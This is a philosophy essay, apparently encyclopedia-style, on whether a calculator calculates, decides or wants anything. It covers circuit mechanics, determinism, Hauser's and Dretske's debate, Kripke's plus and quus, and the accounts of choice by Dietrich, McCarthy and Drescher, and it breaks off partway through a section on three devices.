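# Whether a Calculator Can Decide or Want Anything

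## What is being asked when we ask whether a calculator decides or wants?

Philosophers of mind and action use simple machines such as pocket calculators and thermostats as test cases for what it takes to decide, to want, or more generally to be an agent. An agent is a thing that can act, rather than one in which events merely happen, and agency is that capacity or its exercise. People are the clearest examples of agents, and stones are presumably not agents. A calculator is harder to classify because it correctly answers questions that people have to think about, but does so through a mechanism that anyone with a little patience can follow completely.

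Philosophers use the calculator as an example largely because of that transparency. Two people who disagree over whether an animal wants something may have different guesses about what goes on inside it. If they agree on exactly how a calculator works and still disagree over whether it decides or wants anything, their disagreement must be about what deciding and wanting are.

### From the key to the display

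Explain That Stuff's *Calculators*, a popular guide to the electronics, describes what happens when someone enters a sum such as 2 + 3. Pressing the 2 squashes a rubber button under the key, which pushes two layers of the keyboard sensor into contact and closes a circuit. The number keys connect to four output lines, and the wiring alone determines which lines each key switches on (0010 for the 2, 0011 for the 3). These patterns are the numbers in binary code, which uses only the symbols 0 and 1 (off and on) and has places for ones, twos, fours and eights instead of ones, tens and hundreds.

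Pressing + leaves the first number in a small memory called a register, and the 3 then goes into another. Pressing = sends both numbers through an adder, a circuit built from logic gates. A gate is a small circuit whose output depends only on its inputs. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and an XOR ("exclusive or") gate only if exactly one of them is. A half adder sends the same two binary digits to an XOR gate, which gives the digit to write in that column, and an AND gate, which gives the digit to carry.

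Every column after the first may also receive a carry from its right, so it needs a somewhat larger circuit with three inputs. Plus Magazine, a mathematics magazine, gives the complete rule for such an adder. If no input is on, the result for the column is 0 and nothing carries. One input on gives a 1 and no carry, two give a 0 and a carry, and three give a 1 and a carry. For 2 + 3 the columns come out like this:

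| Column | Digit from 2 | Digit from 3 | Carry in | Result | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Twos | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 101, which means one four, no twos and a one, or 5. (Calculators typically code each decimal digit as its own group of four binary digits, according to the engineers' association IEEE, but this makes no difference for a sum below ten.) Further gates then set the display, where each digit is made of seven bars. Live Science's *How Do Calculators Calculate?* traces this step for a 4, where the gates for the top bar output a 0 and the bar stays clear. For a 5, they output a 1 and the bar darkens. Long multiplications and divisions are mostly many small additions and subtractions in a row.

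### In what sense the result is determined

A system is deterministic if its state and inputs at one time fix what it does next. The adder is a very clear example, and teachers use it as one. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 09 Self Quiz*, written for students of an introductory philosophy textbook, opens its questions on free will by asking what it means to call a calculator deterministic.

Philosophers more often ask whether the world as a whole is deterministic. Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, it is if, given the way things are at one time, natural law fixes the way things go afterward. Philosophers and physicists disagree about whether the world is deterministic, and even about whether anyone could find out. Calling a calculator deterministic is a narrower claim. Parts of the world can behave very regularly even if chance events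 happen elsewhere, so a calculator can be reliable in a world that is not deterministic.

A calculator's reliability also has conditions. Pressing 2, +, 3, = produces a 5 provided the battery has charge, no contact has corroded, and water hasn't damaged the circuits, and the list of such conditions has no natural end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with an example in which the start of a football game on television is enough to make a man called Ted go to the fridge for a beer, unless an asteroid is approaching his house. Calling a calculator deterministic therefore describes how it behaves while it works as built.

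A result can be determined without being predictable or fated. Few people could give the square root of 747 before pressing the key, but the answer, about 27.33, is as fixed as the 5. A fated event happens no matter what anyone does, whereas the 5 depends on which keys someone presses. If they press 4 instead of 3, the display shows 6.

If the whole world is deterministic, then Ted's trip to the fridge follows from the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature, as surely as the 5 follows from the keys pressed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) defines compatibilism as the thesis that free will is compatible with determinism, so that people could choose freely even in such a world. Incompatibilism is the view that they could not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these as the two dominant positions on the subject. An incompatibilist who thinks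 determinism is false may well believe that people choose freely. A compatibilist need not accept that calculators choose, since the view is only that determinism does not rule out free choice, and choosing may require much more than that.

### Calculating and deciding

Ordinary speech about machines mixes at least three questions: whether a machine calculates, whether it decides, and whether it wants anything. Explain That Stuff says a calculator's processor chip figures out which key somebody has pressed. Live Science uses the same verb for the gates that set the display, but puts it in quotation marks. Whether the quotation marks belong there depends on which of these mental words is at issue.

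Most people would readily say that a calculator calculates. Some philosophers deny even this. Others, including Larry Hauser, accept it and use it to argue that calculators think.

Deciding differs from calculating in that a decision settles what to do among alternatives. Somebody who adds 2 and 3 on paper has calculated, but she has not decided that the answer is 5. At most she decided to do the sum, to check it, or to stop there. So even if a calculator does calculate, it does not follow that it decides.

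Philosophers disagree about what settling a question requires, and the disagreement begins with a puzzle about people. If deciding is something one does on purpose, then deciding to take the train would seem to require a prior intention to decide to take the train, and anyone who has that intention has hardly anything left to decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, Alfred Mele replies that the intention behind a decision is usually just the intention to settle the question at hand, in this case how to travel. Pamela Hieronymi holds instead that settling a question about what to do or believe is already a kind of mental agency, and that it involves a different sort of control from the kind people have over their limbs. To find out whether a machine decides, one could therefore look for a prior intention, as Mele's account requires, or for a take on things that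 the machine can form and revise, as Hieronymi's requires.

### Wanting and believing

Philosophers usually introduce wanting, or desire, by contrasting it with believing. A belief should fit the world, whereas a want is satisfied when the world comes to fit it. They call this a difference in direction of fit. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) quotes the standard illustration, which comes from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round the shops with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. Suppose the man comes home with margarine. If his shopping list has butter on it, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective's record has butter on it, the mistake is in the record, and the detective should correct it.

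The contrast between belief and desire is easier to grasp than to define. Michael Smith tried to define it by how each responds to a conflicting perception. A belief that the road is dry tends to disappear when the road looks wet, while a desire for a dry road tends to persist and move its owner to do something about it. Sobel and Copp object that a driver who sees what look like puddles on hot tarmac still believes the road is dry, because she knows they are an illusion. Counting only the perceptions she accepts as accurate would make the definition circular, since accepting a perception as accurate is itself a belief. Some desires also fail to fit the definition. A fair-weather fan stops wanting her team to win when it starts losing, although a desire is supposed to persist. I think the contrast is still useful for pointing out the difference between beliefs and desires, but it can't serve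 as a test to run on a circuit.

Some parts of a calculator seem to work like the detective's record and others like the shopping list. If somebody presses 3 and the register holds the code for 2, the register is wrong, as the detective's record was. The stored + looks more like the shopping list, because if the calculator fails to add the stored numbers correctly, the mistake is in what it does, not in the stored +. But this resemblance isn't enough to show that the calculator wants anything, because a shopper may carry somebody else's list, and a want would have to be the calculator's own.

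According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that a want is a disposition to act. In the simplest version, to want something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about, which oddly implies that a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter. Philosophers therefore often prefer a version that includes belief, in which to want tea is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will get one tea. The difference matters for machines because the simple version requires only a tendency to produce a result, while the amended one also requires beliefs.

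On other theories, wanting something is essentially a matter of taking pleasure in the thought of having it, of its seeming good, of attention that keeps returning to reasons for it, or of a form of learning driven by reward. Galen Strawson, who defends the pleasure theory, holds that desire requires consciousness, so on his view nothing that lacks experience wants anything, whatever it does. On the learning theory, by contrast, a creature that can neither move nor feel can still have wants, so long as it represents things and learns in the right way. People who start from such different theories are unlikely to agree about calculators.

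### The standard account of action

In a very broad sense, anything that causes change acts, as acid acts on metal. Philosophers of action usually mean something narrower. The account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls standard goes back to Anscombe and Donald Davidson, and it starts from the observation that one event can be described in many ways. Suppose you come home, turn on the light, and thereby alert a burglar you didn't know was there. Alerting him is still something you did, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". An event that is not intentional under any description is not an action. When a calculator shows a 5, it also drains its battery a little and perhaps settles an argument about a bill. On this account, none of this is the calculator's action unless it did so intentionally under some description.

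Davidson added a theory that an action is intentional when the agent's mental states cause it in the right way. You wanted light and believed that the switch would provide it, and together these moved your hand. The phrase "in the right way" is needed because of cases like Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and intends to loosen his grip. The intention unnerves him so much that his hand slips. His mental state caused the movement he intended, but he did not let go on purpose. Philosophers have found it very hard to say in general what goes wrong in such cases, and this remains the theory's most persistent problem.

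The word "intentional" can cause confusion here. In philosophy of mind, intentionality is the property of being about or directed at something, as a belief may be about the weather. This is different from doing something on purpose, but the standard theory connects the two. It holds that intentional actions are caused by beliefs and desires, which are normally about something, such as light, switches or tea. On that theory, a machine with no states that are about anything could not act intentionally, however apt its behaviour.

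Some philosophers think the standard theory is too demanding. They recognise simpler forms of agency that need no mental representation of a goal, often citing bacteria as an example. One can accept these forms and still keep the standard theory as an account of one important kind of agency.

In *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), the philosopher Hong Yu Wong cautions that we have to ask whether an artificial system is an agent at all before we ask which of its movements are actions and which merely happen to it, as when a doctor's tap makes a person's knee jerk. Philosophers can usually start with the second question because they have healthy adult humans in mind, whom nearly everybody takes to be agents. We can tell a system's normal output from one produced by a glitch in the circuit, but Wong points out that this does not by itself show that the system is active in any substantial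 way when it works normally.

### The possible verdicts

One possible answer is that the words apply literally, but in a thin sense. On this view, a calculator or a thermostat really does decide or want something, though its deciding or wanting involves far less than a person's. Anyone who holds this view needs to explain which parts of ordinary deciding and wanting the thin sense includes and which it leaves out.

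Another view is that "decides" and "wants" are figures of speech. Wong describes sceptics who treat talk of machines doing things like talk of volcanoes destroying villages or detergent cleaning stains. They think everyone understands such talk and nobody should conclude that it implies a purpose.

Some apply the same reasoning to people. If a calculator does not decide because its state and inputs fix its output, and the same holds of human beings, then human beings do not decide either. This conclusion requires both incompatibilism, or something close to it, and the claim that what people do is determined. It also bears much more on deciding than on wanting, since incompatibilism does not rule out that a person whose every movement follows from the laws of nature still wants things.

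According to Daniel Dennett's view, the intentional stance, it is correct to say that a thing has beliefs and wants when doing so successfully predicts its behaviour. Most defenders of the standard theory of action hold that this is correct only if the thing has the right internal states, with the right contents, however well the predictions turn out.

The answer need not be the same for every verb. A person could hold that a calculator literally calculates, decides only figuratively, and wants nothing.

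## Does a calculator even calculate?

Someone who agrees that a calculator literally calculates may think she has conceded very little. Larry Hauser argues that she has conceded that it thinks. Hauser (1993), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing*, calls his own calculator Cal and reasons as follows:

1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. So Cal thinks.

Both premises look obvious. People often say that calculators add and divide, and doing a sum in one's head seems as good an example of thinking as any. Most people still reject the conclusion. To do so consistently, they have to reject a premise or show that a word changes its meaning partway through the argument, as "bank" does in the argument that banks lie beside rivers, that a woman's savings are in a bank, and that her savings therefore lie beside a river.

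Hauser spends most of the paper on the suspicion that Cal calculates only in name. If so, real calculating must require something Cal lacks. He considers four traditional marks of the mind that might be missing: consciousness, autonomy, intentionality and unity.

### Consciousness and autonomy

According to the objection from consciousness, nothing really calculates unless there is something it is like for it to calculate. Hauser replies that nobody can check which things besides themselves are conscious. If we relied on consciousness to tell what thinks, we ought to doubt that other people think. We don't doubt this, so we must be using some other criterion. He adds that a critic who applies a criterion only to machines begs the question.

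This reply is about how we recognise thinking, which may be different from what thinking is. Doctors recognised bacterial infections by fever long before they could detect the bacteria. A critic could say that thinking requires consciousness, and that we reasonably infer consciousness in other people because their bodies and behaviour are much like ours. Cal has neither a similar body nor much behaviour. Hauser has shown that the critic needs an account of this kind, but he hasn't ruled one out.

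The objection from autonomy is that computers have no will of their own and can only do what we tell them. Hauser asks how anyone knows that people are different. A feeling of freedom would give each person evidence only of her own freedom, and perhaps not even that. The critic would also have to show that some human acts are free in a sense that determinism rules out, and that no act of a computer could be. Hauser is far more confident that he and other people have beliefs and desires than he is of any such doctrine.

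The computer scientist William Rapaport commented on the paper when Hauser first presented it, at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in 1991. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport 2005) reproduces the paper with these comments and Hauser's reply. Rapaport agrees with Hauser about autonomy. He says that our physical makeup determines what we can do, just as a calculator's does, and he denies that calculators are entirely predictable. On many models, for example, entering a number, pressing × and then pressing = repeatedly produces the number's higher powers, a feature that the instructions often leave out.

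### Whether the numerals mean anything to Cal

Hauser takes the objection from intentionality more seriously. In John Searle's version, a computer's symbols are about things only to the people who use it, so Cal merely behaves as if it were calculating. Hauser suspects this is the objection from consciousness again, because Searle gives no outward sign that would distinguish symbols that mean something to their owner from symbols that don't.

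Hauser prefers the version in Dretske (1985), *Machines and the mental*, which does name an outward difference. As he explains it, the word "dog" means dogs to a speaker because the sight and sound of actual dogs led her to use it, or could. A computer can store the information that dogs are animals, but no dog has ever had that effect on it.

Hauser thinks this requirement is too strict even for words for things we can perceive. People blind from birth know that fire engines are red and that red is a colour. Helen Keller, who could neither see nor hear, wrote books full of words for sights and sounds, and it would be absurd to say that most of those words meant nothing to her.

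Numerals are an even harder case for Dretske, since nobody perceives a number and numbers don't cause anything. At most, he could reasonably require that someone who means two by "2" can apply the numeral to pairs of things, as we do in counting. But a person cut off from all outside sensation could still count her breaths, or the times she had carried a digit in a sum. Hauser argues that if so little contact with the world is enough, then Cal has enough as long as it can count key presses and repetitions of its own steps. The binary numeral 10 could then mean two to Cal.

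Rapaport points out that a pocket calculator can't count key presses. He thinks Cal meets the requirement in another way, by linking the numerals on its keys and display with the numbers inside it, and the operation signs with the operations it carries out. But a calculator's internal state is a pattern of on and off, which is arguably just another numeral. Rapaport admits this but doesn't think it matters. It would matter a great deal to Dretske, because linking one numeral to another doesn't connect either to anything besides symbols. Entering a 2 also takes only one key press, so even a perfect record of that event wouldn't be a record of a pair. This seems to me the weakest part of Hauser's defence.

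### One ability on its own

The objection from unity holds that even if no single further ability is necessary, a thing that can only do sums is too limited to think, or even to calculate. Descartes held that thought must be a universal instrument, useful in every kind of situation. Hauser considers a weaker requirement, that thought be flexible enough to be useful in various situations. This would exclude Cal but perhaps not a laptop, which can run any number of programs.

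Hauser imagines that his laptop, Sparky, runs a program that does the same arithmetic as Cal by the same procedures. It would be odd to say that Sparky calculates and Cal doesn't, merely because Sparky could be doing something else. Hauser quotes Dretske's own remark that we don't deny that people can love just because they can't do differential calculus. Anyone who thinks calculating requires other abilities should be able to say which ones, how many, and why.

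Hauser counts Cal as calculating because a person could work through Cal's procedure by hand, and would be calculating if she did. Cal doesn't have to add the way people usually do.

### Minimal and maximal thinking

When Rapaport first read the paper, he thought Hauser was obviously wrong, but his colleagues persuaded him that Hauser was right. He explains this by distinguishing two senses of "thinking". In the minimal sense, a thing thinks if it has at least one mental ability. In the maximal sense, it must have all or most of them, roughly enough to pass the Turing Test, in which a machine has to hold a conversation as a person would.

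In the minimal sense, Rapaport considers the argument sound but unsurprising. He compares its conclusion to the claim that thermostats have beliefs, which he also accepts in a very weak sense of "belief". In the maximal sense, the first premise is false, because being able to do arithmetic is neither necessary nor sufficient for passing the test. He thinks the objections from intentionality and unity also succeed in that sense. Cal can't set itself a problem or interpret its own answer, and it doesn't understand what adding is. Sparky doesn't help either, because word processing is hardly a mental ability and a laptop's programs have little to do with one another.

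Hauser also cites a dictionary that lists judging, inferring, intending, deciding and much else under "think", and he takes any one of these to be enough for thinking. Rapaport replies that a thinker would have to do them all. Hauser seems to be right about the dictionary, since nobody would deny that a woman who is inferring something is thinking, even if she isn't intending anything. Hauser cites a similar list from Descartes, but he concedes that Descartes did require everything on it.

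Hauser replies that his conclusion isn't trivial, because Searle and Dretske both reject it even in the minimal sense. He also denies that "thinking" has two senses. His cat knows where her food bowl is and often wants to go out, but she could never pass the Turing Test. If people think only in the maximal sense, then she doesn't think in the sense that people do. Hauser finds it more natural to say that people have more mental properties than cats. Similarly, Lake Michigan contains far more water than a glass, but both contain water in the same sense. Rapaport himself says that thinking comes in degrees, which to Hauser suggests a single meaning that applies to a greater or lesser extent.

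The comparison with the lake is a good reply to the charge of ambiguity, but it doesn't establish that Cal thinks. "Rich" also has one meaning and comes in degrees, yet a man with a single coin is not rich. One mental ability is enough for thinking if "thinks" works like "contains water", but not if it works like "rich". Ordinary speech seems to favour Hauser when we describe what somebody is doing, because a person doing a sum is certainly thinking. It is less clear that we would call something a thinking thing if it could only do sums.

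### Who does the adding

Rapaport can hardly imagine on what basis anyone would deny that Cal calculates, but Dretske does deny it. He thinks people do the adding and calculators are the instruments they use. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, Dretske (1986) distinguishes the actions agents perform with instruments from the operations the instruments themselves perform. In his view, a computer's own operation is to manipulate electrical impulses to which people have assigned numerical meanings. It doesn't do arithmetic, because symbols are information only for something to which they are relevant.

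Some instruments perform the activity we use them for. A dishwasher washes dishes, no matter who loads it. But when a clerk uses a rubber stamp to print a signature, the clerk does the signing. Washing depends on the result, while signing also depends on what the mark means and who takes responsibility for it. Dretske in effect treats adding like signing, while Hauser treats it as a procedure that anything can carry out.

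Rapaport describes someone who never learned to add but has instructions for using a calculator. He says she adds by pressing the buttons, even though she could truthfully say that she doesn't know how to add. This fits Dretske's view in that the person counts as adding. Someone using an abacus makes every move herself, so it is natural to say that the abacus calculates nothing. But the calculator user doesn't carry any digits, so either the machine carries out the steps of the addition or nobody does. Rapaport concludes that anything that executes an algorithm (a fixed step-by-step procedure) for calculating does calculate.

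Ludwig Wittgenstein asked in his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* whether a calculating machine calculates. Raleigh's *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms* collects the relevant passages. Wittgenstein imagines a calculating machine that came into existence by accident. Somebody accidentally presses its knobs, or an animal walks over it, and it gives the product of 25 and 20. He comments that "it is essential to mathematics that its signs are also employed in mufti", meaning in plain clothes. Numerals belong to mathematics because people also use them outside it, to count apples or pay bills, whereas nobody uses the accidental machine's numerals for anything.

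Wittgenstein applies the same standard to people. He imagines a "human calculating machine", a person trained to read through proofs, nodding at each correct step and shaking his head at each mistake, who understands nothing else. So whether something really calculates doesn't depend on whether it is made of flesh or circuits, and Raleigh thinks Wittgenstein was open to the possibility that a machine with the right surroundings and history could do it.

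An ordinary calculator differs from the accidental one because people pay what its display shows. But people do the paying, and Dretske can say that this is his point. In his remark, Wittgenstein says that calculating requires a use for the numerals, but he doesn't say whether the use must be the calculator's own.

Robert Cummins would disagree with both of them. In *Interpretational Semantics*, he argues that a device adds if we can interpret its key presses and displays as numbers in such a way that entering two numbers normally causes it to display their sum. The labels on the keys need not matter. If archaeologists dug up an adding machine with the wrong labels and crossed display wires, they could work out which key stood for which number by finding the interpretation under which the machine adds. Cummins thinks the machine's symbols represent numbers because it adds, whereas Dretske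 thinks it can't add because its symbols don't mean numbers to it.

Cummins has to limit how a machine can be interpreted. Suppose somebody claims that an adding machine really multiplies. Entering 2 and 2 displays a 4, which is the right product. But entering 1 and 3 also displays a 4, which would now have to mean 3. The only way to keep up the interpretation is to ignore the display and do the multiplication oneself. Cummins answers that the system, not the interpretation, has to do the work. He admits that he can't define where that limit lies, but assumes there is one because the usual explanation of how adding machines add is correct, which Dretske would hardly accept.

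### Plus and quus

Even without such far-fetched interpretations, it may be unclear which function a calculator computes. In *Can Calculators Add?*, Goff illustrates the problem with a calculator that can only handle numbers below 100. He borrows a function called "quus" from Saul Kripke, who raised the problem in interpreting Wittgenstein. Quus gives the same result as addition when both inputs are below 100, and otherwise gives 5.

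| Inputs | Plus | Quus | Display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 57 and 68 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| 99 and 99 | 198 | 198 | 198 |
| 100 and 2 | 102 | 5 | Cannot be entered |

Everything the calculator can do fits both addition and quus. Goff concludes that there is no fact about whether it adds or "quadds". A better calculator has the same problem, because every calculator has some largest number it can handle, and one can define a new version of quus that departs from addition just beyond that number.

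Alex Popescu, commenting on Goff's post, argues that engineers who understand a calculator's mechanism can see that it adds. An adder applies the same rule in every column, and no part of it checks whether a number has reached 100 and switches the answer to 5. Another commenter, Will Clausen, replies that any physical structure still fits more than one function.

Popescu is right that a larger calculator would need an extra part to compute quus. The small one wouldn't, because it never receives an input that requires the part. If somebody forced a 100 into it, it would very likely show an error or drop a digit, which is the wrong answer for both functions. To say that it was adding all along, we have to treat that result as a limitation or a fault, and we can do that only if we have already settled what it was supposed to compute. Wittgenstein similarly observed that we talk as if a machine's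 future movements were already in it, and forget that its parts may bend, break off or melt. Raleigh takes this to mean that we can't tell from a description of a mechanism alone which of its movements are correct.

Brains are finite too, and some numbers are too large for any brain to deal with. By the same reasoning, there is no fact about whether a brain computes plus or quus. Goff is nevertheless certain that he adds, and he infers that his mathematical thought can't be reduced to the physical functioning of his brain. The philosopher James Ross had earlier made a similar argument that thinking can be determinate in a way that no physical process is. Clausen's comment gives a reason to share Goff's certainty, which is that anyone who denies that people can think of addition, as opposed to quaddition, has to understand addition to deny it.

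A third commenter, who is less certain, thinks there is no further fact about which function either a person or a calculator carries out. He says a person differs in having a general idea of addition and believing that she is following it, though a more advanced machine might also have such a belief. But if the belief is just a state of a finite brain, Goff can ask what makes it a belief about plus.

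As Raleigh reads him, Wittgenstein himself looks beyond the individual brain for an answer. If somebody adding 2 each time reaches 1000, 1002 is the right next number partly because there is a practice of counting, which has a use and in which people accept correction from others. A calculator takes part in that practice at most as a tool.

So unless something besides a finite mechanism determines what people are doing, the problem doesn't show that calculators fall short of people. Goff and Ross think there is something else, and so does Wittgenstein on this reading, though in a very different way. Someone who thinks human arithmetic is just the workings of the brain can't use quus to deny that Cal adds, because she would have to deny that she adds too.

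### Two ways to multiply

When Hauser compared Cal with Sparky, he stipulated that they follow the same procedure. Dietrich (1990), in *Computationalism*, explains why that might matter. He describes two devices that take a pair of numbers and output their product. Given 4 and 7, one adds four sevens, while the other looks up the entry for 4 and 7 in a large stored table of products.

Dietrich says that only the first device is a multiplier. Its procedure is productive, meaning roughly that it would work for any multiplication problem, given enough memory. The second device's procedure is also productive, but it is a procedure for looking things up, and it would keep working however large the table became. Somebody has to know or compute the products before they go into the table, so building the second device requires something that really multiplies.

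Dietrich argues that we have little reason to say a device computes a function unless we can see how it does so. He holds this even though both devices are finite, and a large enough table would let them solve exactly the same problems. We can use the second device to get products, but that doesn't mean it multiplies, just as using a calculator as a doorstop doesn't make it a doorstop. He concedes that if the two devices took the same time and gave off the same heat, and nobody could open them, it would be reasonable to say that both multiply.

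This concession shows that Dietrich is asking what we are justified in saying. He acknowledges that infinitely many functions fit any finite record of inputs and outputs, and that examining the inner steps doesn't rule out the alternatives. He thinks we may still settle on multiplication once we find an understandable procedure that explains the behaviour. That is a sensible rule for choosing between plus and quus, but it won't satisfy Goff, who wants to know whether there is a fact about which function the calculator computes.

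Dietrich's distinction is also awkward to apply to people. Most adults remember from school that four sevens are 28, which is more like looking up the answer than adding. But they could work it out if they forgot, and they can multiply numbers that weren't in any table they learned. An adder is similarly mixed. The rule for a single column is short enough to write out as a table, but the circuit is productive because the same rule works for any number of columns. By Dietrich's standard, there is a good case that an ordinary calculator adds, and a better case than for a card with the answers printed on it.

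### Calculating without wanting

If Cal does calculate, and calculating is thinking, it doesn't follow that Cal wants or decides anything. Hauser claims only that Cal has at least one kind of mental state, and explicitly does not claim that it is a unified, conscious or autonomous self. Wanting is on his list of mental properties and deciding is in his dictionary's entry for "think", but having one property on a list is no evidence of having the others. Cal may be able to add without wanting anything, just as Hauser's cat wants to go out but can't add.

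A similar argument about wanting would need the premise that Cal wants something, and people don't accept that as readily as they accept that it adds. Hauser's best argument about adding doesn't apply to wanting either. A person who works through Cal's procedure with pencil and paper is calculating, which is a good reason to think that calculating requires only the procedure. But if she worked through the steps of a thermostat's control circuit the same way, she wouldn't thereby want the room to be warmer.

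## Can a deterministic device make a decision?

A calculator can divide by repeated subtraction. To divide 6 by 2, it subtracts 2 three times to reach 0, then displays 3. For 6 ÷ 0, the same procedure would keep subtracting 0 from 6 and never finish. Designers therefore make the calculator check the divisor first. If the divisor is 0, the calculator displays an error, and otherwise it divides.

Programmers call such a test a branch, because its result determines which of two things the calculator does next. Nothing else in a calculator looks as much like a decision, but the test only compares a number with 0. Whether this counts as a decision depends on what else a decision requires, and on whether people have it either.

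### Writing a paper or watching football

Dietrich's article contrasting two ways of multiplying is mainly about computationalism, the thesis that cognition is the computation of functions. He observes that most people credit both humans and computers with making decisions, but credit only humans with intentionality. He argues that if computationalism is true, this is almost exactly backwards, because both have intentionality and neither makes decisions.

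He begins with what he takes to be the ordinary view of deciding. In his example, he has a paper to write, and there is football on television. Football would be more relaxing and fun, but writing is fulfilling, and he has promised people the paper. He weighs these and sees that his duties outweigh his desire for fun. On the ordinary view, he still hasn't decided. Seeing which option scores highest doesn't force him to work, so he must also use his will to choose work. Even a man with no pressing duties needs a little will to go and watch the football, because without it he would just stay sitting in front of his monitor.

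Computationalism does not need this last step. Dietrich replaces it with a branching function, which takes a condition and selects what to compute next. For example, if a person's duties outweigh the desire for fun, the function selects working on the paper, and otherwise it selects watching football. Once the condition has a value, the next function runs automatically, as it does in a computer. The procedure and its initial state determine the whole sequence (leaving aside random events), which leaves no role for the will. Dietrich can still distinguish writing a paper from breathing, which people don't normally decide to do, because different kinds of procedure produce them.

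One might object that a person sometimes ranks his duties below his fun and works anyway, which seems to take will. Dietrich replies that if his procedure explains what the person did, the person hadn't really ranked his duties lower. This reply is inadequate because it makes a person's ranking whatever moved him to act. Dietrich would do better to reply that a machine could have two sets of scores, one that it prints and another that controls what it does. When the two disagreed, the machine would resemble a man who says he ought to be working as he turns on the television, and no will would be involved.

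Dietrich also tries to show that computationalism can explain why some decisions are harder than others. He distinguishes candidate goals, which take effect or not depending on the result of the branch, from interfering goals, which change the branch itself. If writing and football are interfering goals, the procedure becomes a loop. The football goal lowers the importance of duties whenever they outweigh fun, the writing goal raises it whenever they don't, and the procedure restarts after each change. If duties start at 6, fun stays at 5, and each change is 2, duties alternate between 6 and 4 forever. Dietrich therefore adds an emergency system that steps in after, say, a million rounds and may have to flip a coin. He suggests that, from the inside, this could feel like agonizing over a decision and finally exercising one's will.

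As Dietrich writes it, the loop never ends, even if one goal is much stronger than the other, because both branches restart it. He presumably intends something less rigid, because he also says that the difficulty depends on how intense the struggle is. He offers the loop only as a plausible explanation and has no evidence that brains work this way.

Some philosophers told Dietrich that he had merely made another argument for determinism. He replies that they missed the point, which is to explain cognition scientifically. He thinks that if we can do that without a will, we should leave the will out of the explanation.

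That is a reasonable policy, but it gives a reason to deny that decisions exist only if deciding includes a separate act of will. It is hard to see what such an act would add. If it always follows the highest score, the weighing has already settled the choice. If it sometimes departs from the highest score for a reason, that reason should have been part of the weighing, and if it departs for no reason, it looks more like a malfunction than a decision. So one can agree with Dietrich that there is no such act and conclude that people decide without it. Dietrich himself says that branching captures everything there is to the notion of deciding, and he continues to use the verb "decide" about people.

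If branching were all there is to deciding, a calculator would decide whenever it displayed an error. But its branch differs from Dietrich's in how the condition gets its value. Dietrich has to compare what it would be like to write with what it would be like to watch football before he knows whether his duties outweigh his desire for fun, whereas the calculator can test whether the divisor is 0 without comparing dividing with anything.

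### Choosing as a kind of computation

In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, John McCarthy (2002), one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, treats this kind of comparison as the core of choice. He divides the mechanism that controls action into two parts. The first works out which actions are available and what each would lead to. The second picks the action with the preferred result and carries it out.

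McCarthy writes Result(a, s) for the situation that would follow if the actor did a in situation s. When there are two possible actions, the rule is:

Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the actor prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and otherwise a₂.

McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who always prefers to be richer. One action would leave John with $2 million and another with $1 million. These statements about results don't determine which action John will take, so McCarthy calls them a non-deterministic theory. Adding the rule that John chooses the richer outcome implies that he takes the $2 million. A deterministic process can thus use a theory with several possible futures as a tool. McCarthy thinks people feel they have free will because they can observe the stage in themselves when they have identified their options.

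Taken alone, the formulas are too easy to satisfy, because one could say that a ball on a ridge prefers low ground and chooses the steeper side. McCarthy avoids this problem by requiring the agent itself to compute the results, so whether it chooses depends on its internal structure. The results can be rough, and John needs to know only how much money he would have in each future.

McCarthy's requirement excludes a blink reflex, which protects the eye without comparing anything. He suspects that it also excludes a frog catching a fly, and he recognizes that it excludes much of what people do, since practice often replaces comparison with an immediate response. This last exclusion is a little awkward, because when a chess master sees the right move at once and plays it, we would ordinarily say that she decided to play it. McCarthy has described deliberate choice, and some decisions may not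 involve any. He doesn't insist on calling it free will, and offers "imitation free will" to anyone who objects to the term on philosophical grounds.

Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) draws a similar contrast between situation-action machinery and prediction-value machinery, which Dennett explains in *Pulling Our Own Strings*, an interview with Reason. A situation-action machine works like a person who carries a list of rules, finds the one for his present situation, and follows it without knowing why. A prediction-value machine, which Drescher calls a choice machine, predicts what each possible action would lead to and selects one according to how much it values the outcomes.

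Drescher's 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* illustrates choice in a deterministic world with a simulated creature that has fruit to its right and a cliff to its left. The program fixes everything that will happen in that world. The creature computes that it would get the fruit if it moved right and fall if it moved left, so it moves right. It was never going to move left, but its prediction that it would fall is part of the reason it doesn't. A creature that did nothing because the future was already settled would not get the fruit.

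Drescher therefore rejects the objection that the creature made no choice because the outcome was predetermined. Clark, in his review *Good and Real*, quotes a passage in which Drescher says that one might as well deny, for the same reason, that a motor exerts force. In the talk he makes the same point about adding up a list of numbers. For Drescher, choosing is a process with particular steps, and it takes place if those steps do.

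### Three devices

Suppose somebody enters 7 × 8 on a calculator that multiplies by repeated addition. It adds 7 to a running total and 1 to a count, then tests whether the count has reached 8. The total goes 7, 14, 21, 28, 35, 42, 49, 56, and the calculator displays 56. It has branched eight times, but each test only determined whether to add again, and the calculator never stored 54 or 63 as a possible alternative to 56.

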